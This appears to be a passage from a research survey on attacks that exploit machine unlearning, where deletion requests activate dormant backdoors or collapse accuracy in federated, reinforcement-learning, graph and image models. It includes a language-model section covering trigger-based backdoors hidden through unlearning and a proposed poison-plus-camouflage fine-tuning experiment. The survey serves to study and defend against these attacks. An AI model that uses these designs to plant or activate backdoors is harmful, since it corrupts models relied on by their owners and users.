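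They rejected gradient matching because the client's local model changes every round, so images crafted to oppose one round's gradients would not oppose the next round's. Competing labels are also harder to detect in federated learning than in other settings, because the server never sees the clients' images and nobody there can notice that some are mislabeled.

After training, the malicious client asks the server to forget $C$ but keeps $P$. With exact unlearning, all clients train a new model from scratch, and the malicious client contributes $g_P$ without $g_C$. FedEraser, an approximate method, uses the updates that clients stored during training and corrects them with a little retraining.

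The main experiment had five clients, one of them malicious, and each client's data came mostly from a few classes. The malicious client held most of the images of the target class. It put the trigger on 1,000 MNIST or 850 CIFAR-10 images, about 1.7% of all the clients' data in each case. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a small patch trigger, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After retraining | After FedEraser |
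|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 24.08% | 96.95% | 90.36% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.87% | 91.96% | 68.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.55% | 99.32% | 90.76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.33% | 91.02% | 49.23% |

Benign accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the accuracy of a model trained without the attacker. A fainter trigger, blended into the whole image, was less effective on CIFAR-10. Retraining there raised its attack success rate from about 16% to 70% on ResNet-18 and 80% on VGG-16.

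Deletion clearly activates the backdoor. When a benign client requested a deletion instead, the patch trigger's ASR fell from 24% to 14% on MNIST and from 22% to 10% on CIFAR-10, so the rise depends on deleting the camouflage. Before deletion, the backdoor is no more dormant than in the centralised attacks, and its ASR varies with the set-up. Under a different split of the data among clients, the ASR before deletion was 5.65% for the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 but 40.31% for the blended trigger on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the ASR before deletion was 39.62% with equal numbers of poison and camouflage images and 26.84% with twice as many camouflage images as poison images.

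The ASR before deletion was lowest when the server limited the influence of malicious clients by replacing the average of all clients' updates with the median, or with a trimmed mean that drops extreme values. With these rules, the ASR before deletion was 1.1% to 1.4% on MNIST and 6.6% to 7.2% on CIFAR-10, but after deletion it was still between 77% and 96%. The rules made the poison more dormant by suppressing what remained of the backdoor during training.

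*BadFU* describes FedEraser, an approximate unlearning method, as reconstructing training as if one client had never taken part. That would remove the poison along with the camouflage, so the attack would fail. The FedEraser figures must therefore come from a version that removes only part of a client's data, which Lu and colleagues do not describe. The same doubt applies to the results for SIFU, a method that rolls back training and adds noise. With SIFU, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.69% to 85.59%.

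FedU, an influence-function method, works on individual samples, and using it raised the attack success rate on MNIST from 24.11% to 60.12%. However, the requesting client calculates its own correction, so the server depends on the attacker to carry out the deletion honestly.

These results all come from image classification on small datasets with few clients. An attacker among thousands of phones would have a much smaller $p_m$, and Lu and colleagues expect the attack would then need stronger poison.

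### Trajectories in place of labelled images

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from recorded episodes, called trajectories, and cannot try out actions. Several parties may contribute trajectories, and some may later withdraw theirs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, argue that the camouflage used for images does not carry over, because a recorded step has no fixed correct label. Most offline methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the training target is

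$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards. The target contains the model's own estimate, which keeps changing during training. An attacker who shaped camouflage to oppose the gradient at one moment would find that the gradient had changed.

Their solution is to put the conflict into the actions. The attacker takes recorded trajectories, overwrites a few of the sensor readings in each state with a fixed pattern, and raises the rewards:

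$$\text{poison: } \big(\tilde s_t,\;\pi_{\text{weak}}(\tilde s_t),\;r^*\big)\qquad\qquad \text{camouflage: } \big(\tilde s_t,\;a_t,\;r^*\big)$$

Here $\tilde s_t$ is the state with the trigger and $a_t$ is the action originally recorded. The attacker trained the policy $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ on reversed rewards so that it acts as badly as possible. The reward $r^*$ is the 75th percentile of the rewards in the dataset. The poison makes bad actions look well rewarded whenever the trigger appears, and the camouflage makes the original actions look equally well rewarded. Deleting the camouflage trajectories leaves only the bad actions paired with the trigger. This is close to the competing-labels design, with recorded actions in the role of labels, although the training targets differ.

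The attacker also needs a provider that lets a contributor withdraw one batch of trajectories and leave another in the training data. Wang and colleagues state that the attack is impossible if the provider only deletes all of a contributor's data at once.

A policy has no attack success rate, so they measure how much the trigger reduces the return, the total reward in an episode. If $R$ is the average return without the trigger and $R^g$ the average with it, the performance drop is

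$$\frac{R-R^g}{|R|}\times100\%$$

Each setting had 100 test episodes, and the trigger appeared once per episode, for up to ten consecutive steps. The tasks were Hopper and Walker2d, in which simulated robots with one and two legs, respectively, learn to move forward. The victims used three standard offline algorithms: TD3+BC, which partly imitates the recorded actions; BCQ, which keeps to actions like those in the data; and IQL, which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. The table gives results before the deletion and after full retraining.

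| Task and algorithm | Poison / camouflage | Return without trigger, before → after | Drop before | Drop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 2.5% / 7.5% | 3646 → 3637 | 4.8% | 25.7% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 5% / 10% | 3443 → 3595 | 19.2% | 45.2% |
| Hopper, IQL | 5% / 5% | 3600 → 2825 | 26.0% | 39.3% |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 5% / 5% | 3272 → 3116 | 4.0% | 25.2% |
| Walker2d, BCQ | 3% / 7% | 1716 → 2654 | −6.2% | 33.1% |
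| Walker2d, IQL | 5% / 5% | 1712 → 1438 | 12.7% | 32.3% |

The results for the two TD3+BC victims closely fit the idea of a dormant poison. On Hopper, the trigger reduced the return by 173 points before the deletion and by 934 after it, while the return without the trigger hardly changed.

Concealment failed on Hopper with IQL. The trigger already reduced the return by 26.0% before the deletion, more than it did on either TD3+BC victim after activation. Wang and colleagues set no general limit for an acceptable drop, but they count this case as a failure for any provider whose tolerance is below 26.0%. With a tolerance of 10%, only three of the six combinations would pass. On Hopper with IQL, the deletion also lowered the return without the trigger by 775 points, so the policy got worse in general. The loss due to the trigger rose only from 936 to 1,110 points.

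Walker2d with BCQ has the largest activation gap, 39.2 points, but this figure is misleading. Deleting the camouflage barely changed the return with the trigger, which fell from 1,822 to 1,777. The gap arose because the return without the trigger rose by 938. Before the deletion, the policy performed poorly with or without the trigger, so it hardly looked normal. Wang and colleagues do not claim that any victim policy performs as well as one trained on clean data.

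As a control, they deleted the same number of clean trajectories. In all six combinations, the trigger then lowered the score by much less than it did after they deleted camouflage, which supports their explanation. But the trigger's effect also changed for reasons unrelated to the attack. On Walker2d with IQL, the trigger went from lowering the score by 217 points to raising it by 154, a larger change than the 246-point increase in the trigger's harm attributed to activation. Averaging over 100 episodes does not remove such differences between training runs.

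A comparison with BAFFLE, an earlier backdoor attack on offline reinforcement learning, raises a similar doubt. Retraining after the deletion should leave only an ordinary backdoor like BAFFLE's. But when Wang and colleagues reproduced BAFFLE with the same trigger and 10% poison, the average drop was 16.0%. Their own attack used half as much poison or less, yet the average drop after deletion was 33.5%. On Hopper with IQL, BAFFLE had no effect. Either a difference in how the two attacks build their poison matters a good deal, or much of the result is due to chance in training.

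Concealment also depends on how the tester presents the trigger. When Wang and colleagues repeated it every ten steps, the drop after deletion rose to between 53% and 88%. But on Walker2d with TD3+BC, the drop was 52.3% before deletion and 53.5% after, so the backdoor that had looked dormant in the ten-step test was already fully active. When the trigger appeared every fifty steps, deletion reduced the drop on the same victim from 34.6% to 1.8%.

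Wang and colleagues also tried TrajDeleter, an approximate method that alternates between forgetting the trajectories to be deleted and training on the rest, then briefly stabilises the policy. It took 18,000 updates, compared with 500,000 steps for retraining.

| Task and algorithm | Drop before | Drop after TrajDeleter | Gap | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 10.8% | 25.1% | 14.4 | 20.9 |
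| Hopper, BCQ | 12.8% | 33.4% | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | −9.3% | 26.4% | 35.7 | 39.2 |

The poison therefore still activated after approximate unlearning in these three cases, and the gap was 69% to 91% as large as under retraining. The three cases did not include IQL, the algorithm with the weakest results.

In the threat model, the attacker does not know the victim's algorithm, but in the experiments the attacker had some of that knowledge. Wang and colleagues chose the amounts of poison and camouflage separately for each combination, and trained the weak policy with the same algorithm and settings as the victim, so they do not claim that one fixed attack would transfer between algorithms.

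### The missing experiment in language models

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a language model's training data and then activates the poison with a deletion request. The most closely related work shows that deletion requests can do targeted damage by other means.

The attack closest in method comes from *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The attacker chooses which existing training records the owner should forget, without planting any, to make a reasoning model give a wrong answer with a plausible argument for it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Forgetting a record by gradient ascent makes the attacker's text more likely if the record's loss gradient points in the direction that favours that text, by the same first-order calculation as for the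 gradient-opposing loss. The attacker therefore requests the deletion of the records whose gradients push hardest in this direction. Chen and colleagues tested this on 20 sentences whose sentiment the model had classified correctly. Choosing records worked better than deleting random ones, and adding a crafted string of 20 tokens to each chosen record worked better still. When the request covered 5% of the data, the attack succeeded three times as often with crafted strings as with random ones. Chen and colleagues call the version with unaltered records an "exact unlearning attack", but the owner in their experiments used approximate methods, and the calculation gives no reason to expect the same harm from retraining. In the strongest setting, the attacker also knows the training data and may request the deletion of any record in it, including other people's.

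Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that even ordinary unlearning requests can damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove. A language model may represent two unrelated subjects in overlapping ways, so an update that erases one also degrades the other. The attacker finds subjects that overlap with the real target and asks the provider to forget those. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correctness of answers about certain demographic groups fell from 0.850 to 0.281 on a scale from 0 to 1, although no request had named the groups. Across all settings, correctness on the targets fell by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.052 when the requests named the same number of random subjects. This attack is easier to carry out than a dormant poison because the attacker needs no access to the training data.

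In other attacks, the crafted material is in the deletion request itself. People who ask a language model's provider to forget something usually have to supply the text to be forgotten (*From Anchors to Supervision*, 2026). Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, exploited this by adding common, harmless words to that text. The model then associated those words with forgetting and performed worse for ordinary users whenever their prompts contained them. The deletion thus installs something like a backdoor that was not in the model before.

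*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) combines a hidden trigger with unlearning in a language model, but for a different purpose. The attacker controls the unlearning process and trains the model to hide the forgotten material from normal prompts but reproduce it when the trigger appears. The deletion is therefore incomplete, and no contributor's deletion request activates the hidden behavior.

The missing experiment would be easiest to run on fine-tuning, in which a provider adapts a trained model using a smaller dataset. An attacker could contribute prompts containing a trigger with harmful answers as poison, and similar prompts with normal answers as camouflage. Experimenters could then retrain without the camouflage to see whether the harmful behavior appears. Fully retraining a large model from the start would usually cost too much, so for data used at that stage, the attack's success would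 depend on how well an approximate unlearning method removed the camouflage's effect while preserving the poison's.

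## Damage caused by deleting the poison points themselves

A camouflaged attack leaves its poison in the training data. An attacker can also ask the owner to delete the poison itself. This causes lasting harm only if the deletion leaves the model worse than if the attacker had never contributed any data, which depends on how the owner carries out the deletion.

### What exact retraining rules out

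If the attacker contributed only a poison set $P$ and the owner deletes all of it, exact retraining gives the clean model $A(D)$, no matter how the attacker designed the points. The damage can therefore last only if the owner uses an approximate unlearning method.

The argument has four premises, and each can fail.

- *The request covers all the attacker's points.* If some stay behind, retraining gives a poisoned model, which is how camouflage deletion works. The owner cannot easily rule this out, because the attacker may have submitted the other points from a different account.
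- *The unlearning is exact.* Approximate methods break this premise, and most of the attacks below depend on that.
- *The rest of the training does not depend on the poison.* An owner who picked the learning rate by comparing models trained on $D\cup P$ will carry that choice into the retraining. Other contributors may also see the poisoned model and decide to withdraw records of their own, so that the remaining data is no longer $D$. Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied requests that depend on published models in this way, as Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) note in *Hard to Forget*.
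- *The harm lies in the new model's predictions.* Retraining takes computing time, and an attacker may be content to waste it.

Damage here is measured against the clean model. If the attacker's points had improved the model, deleting them lowers accuracy even under exact retraining, but only to the level that the clean data supports.

Exact deletion is fast for linear regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models. The owner can compute the retrained model directly, with a short calculation whose length does not depend on the values in the data. Deep networks have no such shortcut. Marchant and colleagues point out that models with this shortcut are immune to their attack, and by the argument above these models are also immune to lasting loss of accuracy.

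### Using up the error budget of certified removal

*Hard to Forget* predates *Hidden Poison* and attacks the computing time that unlearning is supposed to save. Its target is certified removal, a form of approximate unlearning with a guarantee, which comes from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. For every training set $S$, every deleted point $z$ and every set of models $\mathcal T$, the method must satisfy

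$$\Pr\big[U(A(S),z)\in\mathcal T\big]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big[A(S\setminus z)\in\mathcal T\big]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. (This $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter and has nothing to do with the pixel limit of earlier attacks.)

The guarantee also limits damage to accuracy. Let $\mathcal T$ contain every model that the owner would consider broken. With the values Marchant and colleagues used, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, certified removal gives a broken model at most 2.73% of the time if retraining would give one 1% of the time. An attacker can do little to the predictions within that limit, but can force the owner to do a lot of computation to stay within it.

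The method works for linear models such as logistic regression. During training the owner adds a random term $b^{\top}\theta$ to the loss, where each entry of $b$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This shifts the trained parameters by a random amount, which hides small errors in later updates. To delete points, the owner applies an influence-function update $\Delta\theta$. If the update were perfect, the gradient of the new loss would be zero at the new parameters. It usually isn't, so the owner keeps an upper bound $\beta$ on the size of that gradient and increases it with each deletion:

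$$\beta\;\leftarrow\;\beta+\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of the remaining inputs and $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. The bound works like an error budget. The owner retrains from scratch, and resets $\beta$ to zero, once it exceeds

$$\beta_{\max}=\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\log\big(3/(2\delta)\big)}}$$

With $\sigma=10$, the main setting in the experiments, the budget is about 2.28.

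The update $\Delta\theta$ appears twice in the increment, so a point whose removal moves the parameters twice as far uses four times as much of the budget. To find such points, the attacker takes ordinary training examples, keeps their labels and adjusts their features in ten gradient steps. After each step, the attacker cuts the changes back to a fixed limit, which for the images was an average of 0.05 per pixel on a 0 to 1 scale. In most experiments, the attacker maximised $\|\Delta\theta\|$ and ignored how the crafted points affected the trained model. On MNIST restricted to the digits 3 and 8, this shortcut took about 9 seconds instead of 39 and weakened the attack only slightly.

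Marchant and colleagues tested logistic regression on that dataset, on the full MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on sensor recordings of human activities. The attacker planted 20 to 50 points, less than 0.3% of the training data in each case, and had the owner delete them one at a time. The middle column shows how many deletions the owner handled with fast updates before the first retraining, averaged over 100 runs. The last column shows the share of deletions that forced the owner to retrain in a longer test with 500 crafted points.

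| Dataset | Fast deletions before first retraining, without → with attack | Deletions that forced retraining, without → with attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 → 18.5 | 1.27% → 4.43% |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 132 → 8.15 | 0.66% → 7.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 → 38.9 | 0.78% → 2.18% |
| Human activities | 42.2 → 8.95 | 2.37% → 9.37% |

The crafted points hardly affected the initial model. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points with the small poison sets and 0.8 percentage points with 500 crafted points.

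Full retraining takes roughly a thousand times as long as a fast update, a figure that Marchant and colleagues take from the method's inventors. At the rates in the last column, the average deletion on the two-digit dataset takes as long as 7.6 fast updates without the attack and 78 with it. This is a tenfold increase in computing time, but still about a thirteenth of the time needed to retrain for every request. The tenfold figure assumes that every request comes from the attacker, who supplied about 4% of the training images in that test.

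With less noise and weaker regularisation, the budget is so small that the attack can remove the benefit altogether. In one such setting, the owner could normally handle 5.8 deletions before retraining, but deleting the first crafted point forced a retraining. The attacker does not need to see the victim's data. An attacker who crafted the points from a separate sample of MNIST, knowing only the type of model, forced the first retraining after 19.0 deletions on average, compared with 18.5 for an attacker with full access.

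These points only use up the owner's computing time, so they are not a dormant poison. An owner could avoid this by choosing a deletion method that never retrains, but Marchant and colleagues warn that the crafted points might then leave the data incompletely erased or the model in an unpredictable state.

### Injected nodes that break a graph network

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) used such errors to reduce a model's accuracy in *Attack by Unlearning*. Of the attacks in this section, theirs is the closest to a dormant poison that activates when it is deleted. The attack targets graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network, such as a user of a social platform, from its own features and those of its neighbours. The model's owner knows the labels of some nodes and wants the model to predict the rest.

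The attacker adds new nodes to the graph, for example by opening fake accounts, and chooses their features, labels and links. The owner trains on the enlarged graph. Later the attacker closes the accounts and the owner unlearns them. Zhang and colleagues set three goals:

1. The model should lose much of its accuracy on the unlabelled nodes once the owner has unlearned the injected ones.
2. Before that, its accuracy should be close to normal.
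3. Deletion requests from other people should not set off the damage.

Meeting the third goal lets the attacker control when the damage happens. Otherwise, the first honest user to close an account could break the model and alert the owner before the attacker was ready.

The attacker faces a bilevel problem, since the injected nodes determine the trained model, which in turn determines the result of the deletion. There are two further obstacles. The attacker does not know which unlearning method the owner will use and does not have the labels of the nodes whose classification is to fail. For the labels, the attacker trains a surrogate network on the graph and treats its predictions $\bar y_v$ as if they were correct. The attacker then maximises

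$$\sum_{v\in V_U}L\big(f_v(\theta_P),\bar y_v\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{v\in V_U}L\big(f_v(\theta_{V_0}),\bar y_v\big)$$

where $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, $\theta_P$ are the surrogate's parameters after it has unlearned the injected nodes, and $\theta_{V_0}$ are its parameters after it has unlearned some ordinary nodes instead. The first sum serves the first goal and the second sum the third. There is no term for accuracy before the deletion. Zhang and colleagues assign that goal to a limit on the number of links per injected node, but the second sum probably helps too, because a model that still works after losing a few ordinary nodes will also have worked before.

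In place of the owner's unknown method, the attacker simulates a single gradient step that lowers the loss $L_R$ on the retained nodes and raises the loss $L_P$ on the injected ones:

$$\theta_P\approx\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(L_R-\gamma L_P\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the forgetting. A short calculation shows which nodes are the most damaging to delete. Once training has converged, the gradients of $L_R$ and $L_P$ roughly cancel, so the step is approximately $\eta(1+\gamma)\nabla L_P$. Write $L_U$ for the loss on the unlabelled nodes. Then

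$$L_U(\theta_P)\;\approx\;L_U(\theta)+\eta(1+\gamma)\,\big\langle\nabla L_U,\nabla L_P\big\rangle$$

The last term is positive when training on the injected nodes would also improve the predictions for the unlabelled ones. Under this approximation, the attacker therefore wants nodes that help the model during training, which explains how the model can perform well before the deletion. Retraining would only remove this benefit, but the approximate step can move the parameters well past those that retraining would give.

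Links are either present or absent, so they cannot be optimised with ordinary gradient steps. Instead, the attacker lets each possible link take any strength between 0 and 1 during the optimisation, then keeps only the strongest few for each node.

### How much accuracy the graph attack destroys

The experiments used three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and a network of Flickr images. The attacker injected fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph's node count, each with up to five links. Pubmed has about 19,700 nodes, so it received nearly a thousand fake ones. The attacked model was a two-layer graph convolutional network, a standard design. The experiments tested three approximate methods for unlearning the injected nodes: GIF and CEU, which both use influence functions, and gradient ascent.

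The table shows average accuracy over five runs. Its last column gives the loss of accuracy when the injected nodes had random features, links and labels.

| Method and dataset | Clean model | Before deletion | After deletion | Loss, in points | Loss with random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF, Cora | 85.0% | 81.6% | 61.0% | 20.6 | −1.2 |
| GIF, Citeseer | 73.6% | 73.8% | 20.7% | 53.2 | −1.6 |
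| GIF, Pubmed | 83.1% | 83.5% | 24.4% | 59.1 | 4.9 |
| GIF, Flickr | 43.6% | 43.2% | 28.6% | 14.6 | 0.1 |
| CEU, Cora | 82.1% | 79.0% | 58.0% | 21.0 | −1.4 |
| CEU, Citeseer | 72.4% | 72.7% | 22.8% | 49.9 | −1.3 |
| CEU, Pubmed | 80.8% | 81.0% | 21.5% | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| CEU, Flickr | 44.4% | 43.2% | 28.6% | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, Cora | 84.4% | 82.6% | 47.9% | 34.7 | 31.3 |
| Gradient ascent, Citeseer | 74.2% | 73.5% | 41.4% | 32.1 | 25.6 |
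| Gradient ascent, Pubmed | 83.2% | 82.8% | 68.0% | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Gradient ascent, Flickr | 44.6% | 43.2% | 30.1% | 13.1 | 1.2 |

The largest losses came on Pubmed with the two influence-based methods, where accuracy fell by about 59 percentage points, to between 21% and 24%. This is worse than guessing at random among Pubmed's three classes. When the owner unlearned ordinary nodes from a clean model instead, accuracy on Pubmed fell by less than two points.

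Under GIF, random nodes did little or no harm, so nearly all of the damage came from the optimisation. Under gradient ascent, random nodes caused 80% to 90% of the loss on the three citation networks. The main weakness there is the unlearning method itself, which can wreck a model when used to remove 5% of the graph, so an attacker hardly needs to solve a bilevel problem. CEU on Pubmed lies in between, with random nodes causing about two thirds of the damage.

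Results also varied considerably between runs. Under GIF on Pubmed, accuracy after deletion had a standard deviation of 13.7 points. On Flickr, the standard deviation of the accuracy loss was 10 to 14 points, about as large as the loss itself, so five runs are weak evidence on that dataset.

Before the deletion, the poisoned model's accuracy was within one point of the clean model's on Citeseer and Pubmed. On Cora it was two to three points lower, which an owner with a clean model for comparison might notice.

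To test the third goal, Zhang and colleagues removed the second sum from the attacker's objective. On Citeseer, unlearning an ordinary node then lowered the model's F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, from 73.8% to 65.2%. With the second sum, the score fell only to 72.9%. Deleting the injected nodes did almost the same damage either way. This is good evidence that the second sum works, but they describe the request in this test as a single random node, whereas the attacker deletes 5% of the graph. The proper control would unlearn as many ordinary nodes as the attacker deletes, with the injected nodes still in the model.

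In the threat model, the attacker can see the whole graph but not the victim's architecture, parameters or outputs. The main experiments gave the attacker more knowledge than this, because the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. The attack also worked on two other kinds of graph network, and brought one of them close to random guessing on Cora. Zhang and colleagues also chose the starting point of the optimisation separately for each unlearning method, which an attacker could do only by knowing the method. They used copies of existing nodes for GIF and CEU, and random nodes for gradient ascent.

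With those reservations, the injected nodes meet the definition of a dormant poison, most clearly on Citeseer and Pubmed. The attack is indiscriminate because it lowers accuracy in general, and the loss appears only after the deletion. Zhang and colleagues report no results for exact retraining. If the argument above is right, retraining without the injected nodes would restore the clean model's accuracy, so the damage should last only as long as the owner keeps the unlearned model.

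### Helpful images as the planted set

If deleting useful points does the most harm, an attacker could contribute very useful data instead of anything that looks like poison. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*. They call the data benign because it helps the model learn, but it is still planted. The attacker makes the images for the attack, submits them before training and later asks the owner to delete exactly those images.

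The attacker makes them by dataset condensation, a technique for packing the information in a large dataset into a few synthetic images. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the real images known to the attacker, $m_1,\dots,m_k$ the synthetic ones, and $\varphi_\theta$ a network with random parameters $\theta$ that turns an image into a short list of numbers. The attacker adjusts the synthetic images to minimise

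$$\mathbb E_{\theta}\,\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\theta(x_i)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varphi_\theta(m_j)\Big\|^2$$

so that their average matches that of the real images under many different networks. The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture or unlearning method.

In the main experiments, the attacker knew all the training data and added ten synthetic images per class to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and one per class to CIFAR-100, about 0.2% of each dataset. The attacked model was a ResNet-18. The experiments tested four approximate deletion methods. The first-order update replaces the influence of each deleted image with that of a perturbed copy, and the second-order update rescales this step by the inverse Hessian. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the parameter changes that the deleted data caused during training. The fourth method was gradient ascent. The table gives test accuracy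 after the owner deleted ordinary images and after they deleted the synthetic ones.

| Method | MNIST, ordinary / synthetic | CIFAR-10, ordinary / synthetic | CIFAR-100, ordinary / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 99.06% | 89.52% | 64.38% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.05% / 76.10% | 89.39% / 69.79% | 63.41% / 41.76% |
| First-order update | 99.02% / 60.18% | 89.30% / 67.36% | 63.01% / 35.62% |
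| Second-order update | 99.07% / 51.73% | 89.58% / 57.51% | 64.32% / 42.86% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 99.04% / 44.33% | 86.01% / 10.25% | 47.38% / 3.17% |

On CIFAR-10, deleting 100 synthetic images lowered the model's accuracy by at least 20 points, and after amnesiac unlearning the model did no better than guessing. Owners sometimes repeat an unlearning step to make sure that the data is gone. Over several rounds, accuracy fell by more than 40 points when the deleted images were synthetic, and usually by less than 10 when they were ordinary.

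The damage comes from an update that removes far more from the model than the synthetic images had added. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the knowledge condensed in those images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the real images from which the attacker condensed them are still in the training set, and retraining on those would give the model all the knowledge it needs. In their comparison of attacks, Ma and colleagues also list theirs as unavailable under exact unlearning.

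Some of the damage may also come from how the owner sets the strength of the update. Ma and colleagues tuned each method to forget ordinary images as thoroughly as possible without hurting accuracy, then used the same settings for the synthetic images. An owner who tunes the method once and processes requests automatically would do the same. But an owner who checked accuracy after each step could stop earlier, and the experiments do not show whether a gentler setting would erase the synthetic images without the damage. The experiments also did not allow the owner to repair the model by training it further on the remaining data.

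The attacker can succeed with less knowledge than in the main experiments. When the attacker knew only 1% to 10% of the training data, deletion still caused a drop of at least 10 points, and at 10% the results were close to those with full knowledge. Ma and colleagues report that the attack also works when the attacker has only a related dataset, such as ordinary MNIST for a model trained on digits with coloured backgrounds.

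The synthetic images meet both conditions for a dormant poison because the model works normally when trained on them and its accuracy collapses after an approximate deletion.

### Requests with nothing planted

In other attacks on unlearning, the attacker can do as much damage without tampering with the training data. These attacks are not dormant poisons, because they involve no poison set.

One option, used in the no-poison backdoor attack of Liu and colleagues, is to withdraw ordinary records chosen for their effect. An attacker who has contributed more data can choose more effective records. On CIFAR-10 with a first-order update, the attack success rate (ASR) after deletion was 72.3% when the attacker had supplied a tenth of the training data and 92.3% when the attacker had supplied half. Benign accuracy was 87.1% in the first case and 78.9% in the second. With two other approximate methods,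 the ASR was 58% to 65% for the smaller contribution and 81% to 86% for the larger.

Exact retraining does not protect the owner in the same way here, because the withdrawn records belong to the clean data. Retraining gives $A(D\setminus F)$ instead of $A(D)$, and that model may be worse. A hospital that had supplied nearly all the scans of a rare disease could ruin a diagnostic model's performance on that disease by withdrawing them, however carefully the owner retrained. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues also examined adversarial selection of the forget set under exact unlearning and found that the model is more sensitive to this selection when the forget set is large.

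The attacker can also ask the owner to forget data that was never in the training set, such as the altered copies of training images in the main attack. The attacker computes the gradient, through the owner's unlearning procedure, of the resulting loss on the retained data with respect to the pixels of the submitted images, then repeatedly adjusts those pixels to increase the loss. In the worst case, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set fell to 3.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet it fell to 0.4%.

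Two common safeguards in the unlearning method made little difference. The owner either trains on the retained data during unlearning or penalises changes to the model's predictions on that data. The largest losses on CIFAR-10 were still 89 to 94 points. The attack worked about as well when the attacker prepared the request for one of these variants and the owner used another.

Access to the model matters more. When deletion requests were crafted on a separately trained network and then submitted to the victim, a request for ten images lowered accuracy on the retained data by 48 points on average, but a request for 100 images lowered it by fewer than four. Huang and colleagues report that attackers who can only query the model's loss reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as low as 8.5%. Their detailed results do not support this figure, because the largest drop in test accuracy they list for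 such an attacker is 38 points, which would leave the model right about half the time. The detailed results for ImageNet do show drops of up to 86 points.

The attacker can start from random pixels instead of a real photograph. An attacker with only query access lowered accuracy on the retained data by 67 points by requesting the deletion of ten images made this way. The attacker can also concentrate the damage on one CIFAR-10 class and keep the accuracy loss on the others below 10 points, which is harder for an owner to notice in overall accuracy.

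Ma and colleagues describe related attacks in which contributors ask the owner to forget perturbed versions of images they had supplied. Exact retraining defeats all such attacks, even if the owner never checks the requests. The requested images are not in the training set, so the owner retrains on the same data as before.

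## The trade-off between stealth and activation strength

An attacker with a dormant poison wants little visible change before the deletion and as much harm as possible after it. Several research teams treat these aims as competing. Alam and colleagues, for instance, write in *ReVeil* that an attacker can trade concealment against effectiveness by adjusting the number of camouflage images per poison image. Whether the aims compete depends on the limits on the attacker and on how the owner deletes the data.

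### A hard limit or a weighted sum

Let $V$ measure the visible change in the model before the deletion and $H$ the harm after it. For a backdoor, these could be the attack success rates (ASR) before and after. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{P,\,C,\,F}\; H(\theta_{\text{after}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\theta_{\text{full}})\le\tau,\qquad |P|+|C|\le B,\qquad \|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

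Here $\tau$ is the largest visible change the attacker will risk, $B$ is the number of points they can supply, and $\varepsilon$ is the pixel limit, as before.

A hard limit on $V$ suits an attacker who knows what the owner will notice. If the owner relies on Neural Cleanse, which usually missed backdoors with an ASR below 30% in the *UBA-Inf* experiments, the attacker can set $\tau$ at 30%. But attackers seldom know which checks an owner runs. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, therefore replace the limit with a weighted sum. In the notation used here, the attacker maximises

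$$\alpha\,H-(1-\alpha)\,V$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much risk of detection the attacker accepts. Their attacks target models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, and involve no deletion. For them, $V$ measures how suspicious the poison points look, but the same formula can describe a dormant poison.

Any solution of the weighted sum with $\alpha>0$ also solves the hard-limit problem when $\tau$ is set to the visible change that the solution produces. A more harmful solution within that limit would have scored better on the weighted sum. The reverse is not true, so an attacker who uses a weighted sum may miss some useful compromises at every value of $\alpha$.

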